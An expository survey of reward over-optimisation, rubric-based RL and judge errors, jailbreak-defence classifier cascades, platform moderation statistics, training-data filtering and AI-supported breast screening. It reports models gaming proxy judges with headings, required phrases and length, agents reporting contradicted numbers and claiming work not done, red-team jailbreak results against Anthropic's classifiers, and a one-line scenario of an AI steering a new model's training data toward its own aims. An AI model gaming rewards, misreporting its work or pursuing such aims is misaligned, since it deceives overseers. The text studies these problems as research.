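Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern in 2023. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, and smaller ones trained on its choices supplied the proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score's gain followed these curves:

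selection: d(α − βd)

training: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The α term represents the early improvement, and the β term represents the growing loss from the proxy's mistakes. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, selection would work best at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 drafts per question by the formula for best-of-N selection. Few people generate that many, so selection often stops before it starts to do harm, while training can move a model much further.

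Errors in a score cause over-optimisation only when they put a worse answer above a better one. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly.

Wahi also describes a case that didn't involve changing a model's weights. An automatic system revised a prompt to increase a judge's pass rate for the explanations, which rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The increase came from adopting vocabulary the judge favoured. The system was no more precise at identifying defects, which was its job.

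### Rubric rewards in medicine and science

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a rubric's explicit criteria make it harder to game than a single overall score. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science questions, with rubrics averaging about 30 and 27 criteria respectively. GPT-4o mini marked the criteria during training. Every 20 steps, the researchers tested the model on separate questions with new rubrics, and both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the answers. Sonnet's marks were the gold score, but Sonnet cost at least 20 times as much per token, too much to use on every attempt.

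On the medical questions, the gold and proxy judges' scores both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On the science questions, the gold score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600.

The science model became much worse, but the medical score fell only slightly. It averaged 28.2% over the last 200 steps, three points below its peak, so most of the growing gap between the judges came from the rising proxy score.

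By step 600, the training judge's approval was weak evidence that an answer met a criterion. The judge marked 88% of the medical criteria and 90% of the science criteria as met, and the gold judge agreed with just over half of those marks. If the gold judge was right, the training judge was passing about 80% of the criteria that the answers didn't meet. Youden's index, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, was only 0.14 for medicine and 0.19 for science.

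Some of the criteria were easy to satisfy without giving better advice. One rubric about a common elbow injury in children required the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and a section titled "Upper Age Limit". Others included general criteria, such as good organisation, that recurred across many questions. A model can earn those marks on many questions by learning to open every answer with a tidy list. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

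The training score may have made this worse. It averaged 98% on the medical training questions over the last 200 steps, so the attempts at each question probably had nearly equal scores. GRPO magnifies small differences in score, and many of these may have come from the judge's mistakes.

### Why a fixed bias can't explain the divergence

The gold judge is also a language model and may be stricter than the training judge, but a constant difference in strictness can't make the two curves move in opposite directions. Suppose the training judge always gives 30 points too many. If an answer's true score rises from 25 to 31 and then falls to 28, the judge's score rises from 55 to 61 and then falls to 58, so both peak at the same step. A gold judge that always gave ten points too few would also peak at that step.

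The divergence therefore means at least one judge's errors changed as the model's answers changed. The training judge may have started scoring the new style of answer too high, or the gold judge may have started scoring it too low. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the curves alone can't rule out the second possibility, but the repeated headings and placeholders make the first much more likely.

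A newer training judge would probably be harder to fool than GPT-4o mini, which dates from 2024. But it might only delay the peak, since a model in the previous section learned to fool a judge stronger than itself.

### Changing the criteria at every step

Yang and colleagues' remedy, *Rubric Dropout*, leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. All 16 attempts at a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only some of the time, while an answer that is better in many ways scores well whichever criteria remain.

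The table compares ordinary training with a version that dropped about half of the criteria.

| Gold score | Medical, all criteria | Medical, half dropped | Science, all criteria | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Average, steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too little of each rubric was left.

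The two-point medical gain in the table could be due to chance. The researchers ran nearly every setting only once. The exception was a smaller model on the medical questions, where two runs with the same dropout setting averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, a difference of about three points. The seven-point gain in science is less likely to be due to chance.

Dropping similar criteria together seemed to help further. If a rubric states one demand in three ways and each version has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only one time in eight. Dropping them together removes the demand half the time. Grouping added 0.8 points for medicine and 1.5 for science with the 8-billion-parameter model, although these differences are also small enough to be chance.

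Someone with access to the gold judge could do at least as well as dropout by stopping ordinary training when the gold judge's score peaks. On the medical questions, ordinary training peaked at 31.2% at step 240, above dropout's later average of 30.1%. On science, the ordinary peak was about ten points above dropout's later average. But developers need a trusted score to know when to stop, because the proxy score can keep rising after the gold judge's score starts to fall.

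Another approach is to use a second judge throughout training. In Tian, Li and colleagues' *STAR-GRPO* (2026), one judge marks each answer against a rubric, and a second gives an overall opinion without seeing the rubric. When the two disagree about an answer, that answer has less influence on training. On medical reasoning, the score from a third, independent judge rose from 0.271 to 0.317. The method needs two judgements for every attempt and can't catch a trick that fools both judges.

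Better criteria might also help. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) had a model revise a rubric by comparing the rubric's verdicts with the real outcomes of tasks. The share of failed tasks that the judge passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%. This is a reduction of one third, or three cases, although the paper says the judge passed failed tasks roughly half as often. The method needs some tasks with known outcomes, so it can't help where no outcome is ever known.

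### What this means for an oracle's reward

The low-bandwidth oracle in the first section earned its reward from a measured result, such as how a company's shares performed. Many questions worth asking have no such result within a reasonable time. If users want to know which of 32 criticisms of a safety plan is most serious, they may have to reward the oracle according to a judge's opinion. It would then learn to choose the criticism that the judge finds most convincing.

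Restricting an oracle to a short list of options prevents most of the tricks seen in these experiments. An oracle that can only name an option can't add headings, repeat a required phrase or write at great length. It can still learn which kinds of option the judge overrates, but it can't write new options to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Over-optimisation should therefore be a smaller problem for an oracle than for a model that writes freely, as long as the oracle doesn't influence what goes on the list.

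### Whether open-ended tasks are falling behind

If training keeps improving a model for longer when a reliable check exists, AI should improve faster on tasks that have one. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that this is happening, describing "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". They cite an experiment in which expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents.

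Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese article from the publisher of *Nature*, describes that experiment. The team chose two papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference and gave an AI system the research question behind each one. The system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of computing credit per question. The original authors rated its papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

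The system did the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments, noticed when it had made things up, and didn't game its measures. Its judgement was weaker. It settled on a hypothesis too early, reviewed its own work too leniently and left much of its time and computing budget unused. Two papers are a small sample, though, and researchers may judge someone else's version of their own project harshly. Some experts said tighter controls on the system would fix part of the problem.

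In a larger test, Welleck's *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories proposed follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Nine leading agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agents reported numbers that contradicted the records or claimed work that nobody had done. The agents' output looked like research papers, much as the output of Yang and colleagues' model looked like well-organised answers.

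Agents can also do poorly on tasks that have a reliable check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents could measure their progress by running experiments, but their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.

OpenAI's own figures are more favourable to open-ended work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that its agents complete, without help, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. But they fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models, where tests can catch many mistakes. Success seems to depend on a task's length and difficulty as well as on whether a program can check it.

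There is good evidence of a large gap in 2026, but much less evidence that it is growing. Showing growth would require repeating the same open-ended tests with newer models, as Kapoor and colleagues plan to do, and using a measure that counts partial success. In Welleck's headline result, an agent that meets nine of a scientist's ten conditions fails just like one that meets none, so agents could improve a great deal before that figure rose above zero.

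## Content classifiers that block, screen and filter

A *content classifier* sorts material into classes such as allowed and blocked. It may run on everything that passes through a system, such as every message to a chatbot or every post on a social network, whereas judges and reward models usually evaluate answers that someone has selected. Nearly all the material a content classifier checks is harmless, so it has to cost very little per item and rarely block harmless content.

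### From a score to an action

Most classifiers estimate the probability that an item breaks a rule, and software acts when the estimate exceeds a *threshold*. Developers set the threshold using labelled examples. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes choosing the threshold to meet a target for precision, for the share of violations caught, or for total cost.

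If cost is the target, the best threshold is easy to work out. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful item and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is cheaper on average when pM is greater than (1 − p)B, so

threshold = B / (B + M).

If blocking harmless content is as bad as missing harmful content, the system should block anything with at least a 50% chance of being harmful. If a miss is 99 times worse, the threshold drops to 1%, even though most of what the system blocks will probably be harmless.

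This rule assumes that the probabilities are accurate, meaning that about one in 100 items rated at 1% is harmful. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested this on Jev, the low-cost decision model from the section on judges, and on a similar model called Laya. Jev's confidence was often useful for deciding which cases people should review, but it wasn't consistently accurate as a probability. Giving Laya similar past decisions to consult often changed how many posts it marked as violations without making it better at telling violations from harmless posts. Moving the threshold would have had the same effect without requiring any past decisions.

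### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Classifiers can also work in a *cascade*, in which a cheap one passes doubtful cases to a more expensive one, as Jev did with GPT-6 in the section on judges. The best-documented example protects Anthropic's chatbots against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It is mainly meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

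The first version appeared in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), named after a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model wrote examples of both kinds to train the classifiers. One classifier checked the user's input and another checked the chatbot's output. Together they added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot and raised the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

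*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, describes a system that works in three steps:

1. A *linear probe* scores the exchange while the chatbot is writing. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the chatbot already calculates internally, so it needs almost no extra computation.
2. If the probe's score stays below a threshold, the answer continues. If it goes above the threshold, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange.
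3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 55% on the probe and 45% on the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the final refusal rate was 0.05%, so about one in 110 escalated cases ended in a refusal. The probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm only triggers a second check.

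If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a share e of exchanges reaches the second, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂.

In an earlier cascade, the first stage was a small language model that used about a third as much compute as the second, and about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade took 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. Reducing the second stage's compute would therefore have saved little. Replacing the first stage with a probe saved much more, because a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

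The two stages also tend to make different mistakes. On a fixed set of about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges, combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers, whose scores were more alike. The researchers chose the best weights using the test data itself, which could exaggerate the advantage, but equal weights did almost as well.

The table compares four systems that Anthropic tested. A "serious vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

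| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

There is good evidence that the final system costs about one-fortieth as much as the single classifier, although some of the saving comes from newer models and more efficient software.

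Most of the drop in refusals didn't come from the new architecture. The paper compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but its rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

The evidence on security is encouraging but limited. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and nobody found a method that got all eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. They found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with a 12% chance of finding no more than one. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design, which is somewhat stronger evidence of an improvement. However, experts working outside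 the reward programme found general jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The 2025 version went through more testing, but its 3,000-plus hours of attacks targeted a prototype that refused far more harmless requests. The system with the 0.38% figure faced only automated attacks. It stopped over 95% of them, while the chatbot alone stopped 14%. The 2026 paper tested human attacks and refusals on the same system, so it is better evidence that a classifier can be both hard to fool and tolerable to use.

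A correct verdict is also useless if the surrounding software doesn't act on it. During the 2025 tests, one participant seemed to have found a general jailbreak, but the classifier had flagged the content. A programming error then let up to 128 more tokens through.

### When almost everything is harmless

At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a filter's verdict carries about 0.006 bits of information on average. The filter's value depends almost entirely on its rare refusals, most of which may be mistakes.

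If a classifier with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.05% screens 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, it will flag 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones. By the precision formula in the first section, only about 2% of its flags are correct. A flag is still very informative, because it raises the probability that an exchange is harmful from one in 100,000 to about one in 54. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%.

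A precision of 2% can be acceptable when the only consequence is a refused answer. The system refuses about 53 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops, so it is worth using if a harmful answer does more than 53 times as much damage as an unnecessary refusal. Detailed help with a biological weapon easily does that much damage. The same flags would be a terrible basis for closing accounts or calling the police, because 98% of the accusations would be false.

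The average also doesn't show who gets refused. Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If 1% of traffic concerned biology and chemistry, and all the false flags were on those requests, one in 20 of them would be refused.

Human review can make the flags precise enough for more serious action. A reviewer who confirms 95% of the harmful cases and 2% of the harmless ones would confirm about 90 harmful cases and 100 harmless ones, raising precision to 47%. At five minutes per case, this would take about 425 hours, compared with over 800,000 hours to read all 10 million exchanges.

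Looking at several exchanges from the same account can help even more. Someone who makes 20 harmful requests will trigger about 19 flags. If the errors are independent, an ordinary user who makes 20 requests has only about a one in 21,000 chance of triggering two or more. Errors often aren't independent, since a toxicologist may ask similar questions all day, so a person should still look at the account before closing it.

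Attackers can also try repeatedly. With the same 95% true-positive rate and independent errors, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 harmful requests gets through. A system that only blocks single exchanges therefore protects less than one would expect from that rate.

### Moderation under EU law

Social networks and online shops use classifiers on a much larger scale. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain each decision to restrict content and send the explanation to a public database. In September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion decisions from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, 43% of them fully automated. That is about 9 million fully automated restrictions a day. Classifiers must make far more decisions than this, because the database doesn't include items that they checked and allowed.

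These totals are a poor measure of speech moderation. According to Maynard, who analyses the database on a personal website, Google Shopping accounts for the large majority of entries, almost all of them product listings removed from its marketplace. The entries also don't record whether the automated system was a language model, an image classifier or a simple rule.

The reported share of automated decisions is also unreliable. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined 630 million decisions that the eight largest social platforms submitted to the database for the second half of 2025. TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram labelled none that way, although their own published reports describe extensive automated moderation. X labelled nearly all of its decisions as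 manual, even though it recorded them on the day users posted the content. The totals also conflict, with YouTube's own report counting about 30 million actions it took against user content on its own initiative under its terms of service, while the database contains 170,000.

Platforms must also publish the accuracy of their automated systems. The table gives some of their figures for the same period.

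| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Share of violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Violations are so rare that Facebook can report 100% accuracy while missing almost half of them. YouTube's figures are the most extreme. If all three describe the same items, about 1.1% of items broke the rules, and a system that flagged nothing would also be 98.9% accurate. YouTube's 0.15% may reflect an unusual way of counting, since its figure for advertisements is over 99.9%. Either way, the accuracy figure can't be used to judge how well the system works.

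Appeals provide some outside evidence. In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million decisions, some made by people and some by machines, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies reviewed over 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

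Neither percentage measures the error rate across all decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they think the platform was wrong. At the 2026 pace, platforms would restrict about 15 billion items in two years, so 50 million reversals would be about 0.3% of them. But that figure leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed, and the product listings make it lower than it would be for posts. Platforms also learn little from appeals about harmful content they failed to remove.

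An appeal helps only if the reviewer can see the content the classifier assessed. When Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies, reviewed content removed under platforms' rules on restricted goods, it disagreed with the platform in 65% of cases. In most cases about suspended accounts, the platforms didn't supply the content.

### Reading a policy or learning from examples

A traditional classifier learns a policy from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rules may require new examples and more training. A language model can instead read the policy along with each item, so moderators can change the rules by editing the policy.

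OpenAI released two open models for this purpose. In its *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), a model had to label each text correctly under several policies, and a single mistake counted as failure. The larger model succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5 and 52.2% for a model that OpenAI uses internally. These figures are low partly because the test is strict. For example, a model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies would get all ten right about 48% of the time if its errors were independent.

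OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat these models. They are also slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to decide which content its internal model should examine, which is another cascade. Training a model specifically to follow policies can reduce the cost. *CoPE* (2025) describes a model with 9 billion parameters that did better than GPT-4o at detecting hate speech, with an *F1 score* of 91% against 87%. F1 combines precision and the true-positive rate (TPR):

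F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR).

For a more realistic test, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues hand-labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky (*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, 2026). The table shows results for the subset they drew at random from all posts. In that subset, 2.7% of posts broke the rules.

| System | Precision | Share of violations caught | F1 |
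|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, reading the policy | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (open model), reading the policy | 42% | 67% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6, reading the policy | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |

Bluesky's system combines classifiers with human moderators. Majumdar and colleagues emphasise that Gemini's F1 score was almost three times Bluesky's, but much of the difference could come from the threshold for flagging a post. The random posts included only about 25 violations. Bluesky caught about three and flagged no harmless posts, while Gemini caught about 17 and flagged about 14 harmless posts. A platform that removes posts automatically might reasonably prefer Bluesky's results, while one that sends flagged posts to human moderators would probably prefer Gemini's.

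The base rate also strongly affects F1. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, 84% of which broke the rules, Gemini, Gemma and GPT-5.6 all scored 0.92. Their much lower scores on random posts are a better guide to how they would perform on the whole network.

Llama Guard, a trained safety classifier, scored 0.14 on the random posts, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44. Its developers had trained it to detect unsafe requests and answers in conversations with AI, and giving it Bluesky's full policy didn't close the gap. Trained classifiers seem to work best when their training examples match the policy they have to enforce, while models that read the policy adapt better to a new one.

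Adding specific definitions and exceptions to the written rules roughly halved the share of posts that the policy-reading models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Giving the models past decisions instead of written rules worked almost as well, with an F1 score of 0.59 for Gemini, but reading the examples made Gemini about three times slower and more expensive.

Checking every post on Bluesky would be expensive, even with written rules only. Gemini cost between $26 and $49 for the 4,000 posts, depending on how much of the policy it read. Bluesky's users wrote 1.14 billion posts between March and December 2025, or about 3.7 million a day, so checking them all at those prices would cost roughly $24,000 to $46,000 a day. A cheap first stage that sent only 5% of posts to Gemini would cut Gemini's cost to about $1,200 to $2,300 a day.

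Some mistakes come from how a system applies a rule. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested models on *reclaimed slurs*, insulting words that members of a targeted group use among themselves without hostile intent. Neither general models nor specialised moderation models were consistently better at recognising this use. Even models that recognised it reasonably well tended to treat the posts as hateful or toxic. The people a hate-speech rule is meant to protect may therefore have more harmless posts removed than other users.

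### Choosing what a model learns from

Developers also use classifiers to select training text. For *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) had the language model Llama 3 70B rate about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small classifier on these ratings, applied it to 15 trillion tokens of web text and kept the pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens.

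To measure the effect, they trained small models on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered text. Filtering raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so filtering raised the margin over guessing from 8 points to 12. The classifier could sort the entire collection after training on the 460,000 ratings, which contain at most about 150 kilobytes of information.

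The comparison used equal amounts of text, so it doesn't account for the loss of more than nine-tenths of the collection. A developer who needs 10 trillion tokens would have to repeat the filtered text many times or lower the threshold.

Filtering training data can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a list of suspicious terms to select documents that might be relevant to biological weapons, then a classifier to decide which of them to remove. Models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on the remaining text did about as well on unrelated tests as models trained on unfiltered text. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material afterwards with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering the training data doesn't replace a classifier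 on the finished system.

If a powerful AI filtered a new model's training data, it could favour text that pushed the model towards the AI's own aims, much as it could by scoring the model's attempts in reinforcement learning.

### Breast cancer screening

The strongest evidence that a score can improve people's outcomes comes from medicine. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported breast cancer screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, an AI system called Transpara analysed the images first.

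Transpara isn't a language model. It uses convolutional neural networks, a type of network suited to images, as *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* explains. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe what it gave the radiologists:

- Every examination received a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level.
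- Examinations that scored 8 to 10 also came with marks on suspicious areas, each with its own risk score.
- The riskiest 1% carried an extra flag, and radiologists had instructions to call those women back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Transpara's score also determined how many radiologists read the images, with two reading those that scored 10 and one reading the rest. Radiologists made every decision to clear a woman or call her back.

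*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its main goal of showing that AI-supported screening wasn't substantially worse on this measure.

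In an interim analysis of 80,000 women, AI scores reduced the number of readings by 44%, from 83,231 to 46,345, by identifying the women who were most likely to benefit from a second reader. Having one radiologist instead of two read a random nine-tenths of the examinations would have saved about as much work, but would probably have missed about 0.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Lång and colleagues cite earlier research in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000. In the trial, detection rose from 5.1 to 6.1 per 1,000.

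That choice between one reader and two is a yes/no answer carrying about 0.47 bits of information, since a tenth of the examinations went to two readers. It can explain the lower workload, but probably not the higher detection rate, because every examination in the control group already had two readers. The additional cancers more likely came from the risk scores, the marks or the instruction to recall the riskiest 1%. The trial tested all of these together, so it can't show how much the scores would have achieved without the marks, which also showed radiologists where to look.

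A false-positive rate of 1.5% is workable in breast screening because cancer is fairly common among the women screened, at more than six cases per 1,000. About 28% of the women called back in the AI group had cancer. In the earlier example of 10 million chatbot exchanges, 100 of them harmful, a 1.5% false-positive rate would produce about 150,000 false alarms.
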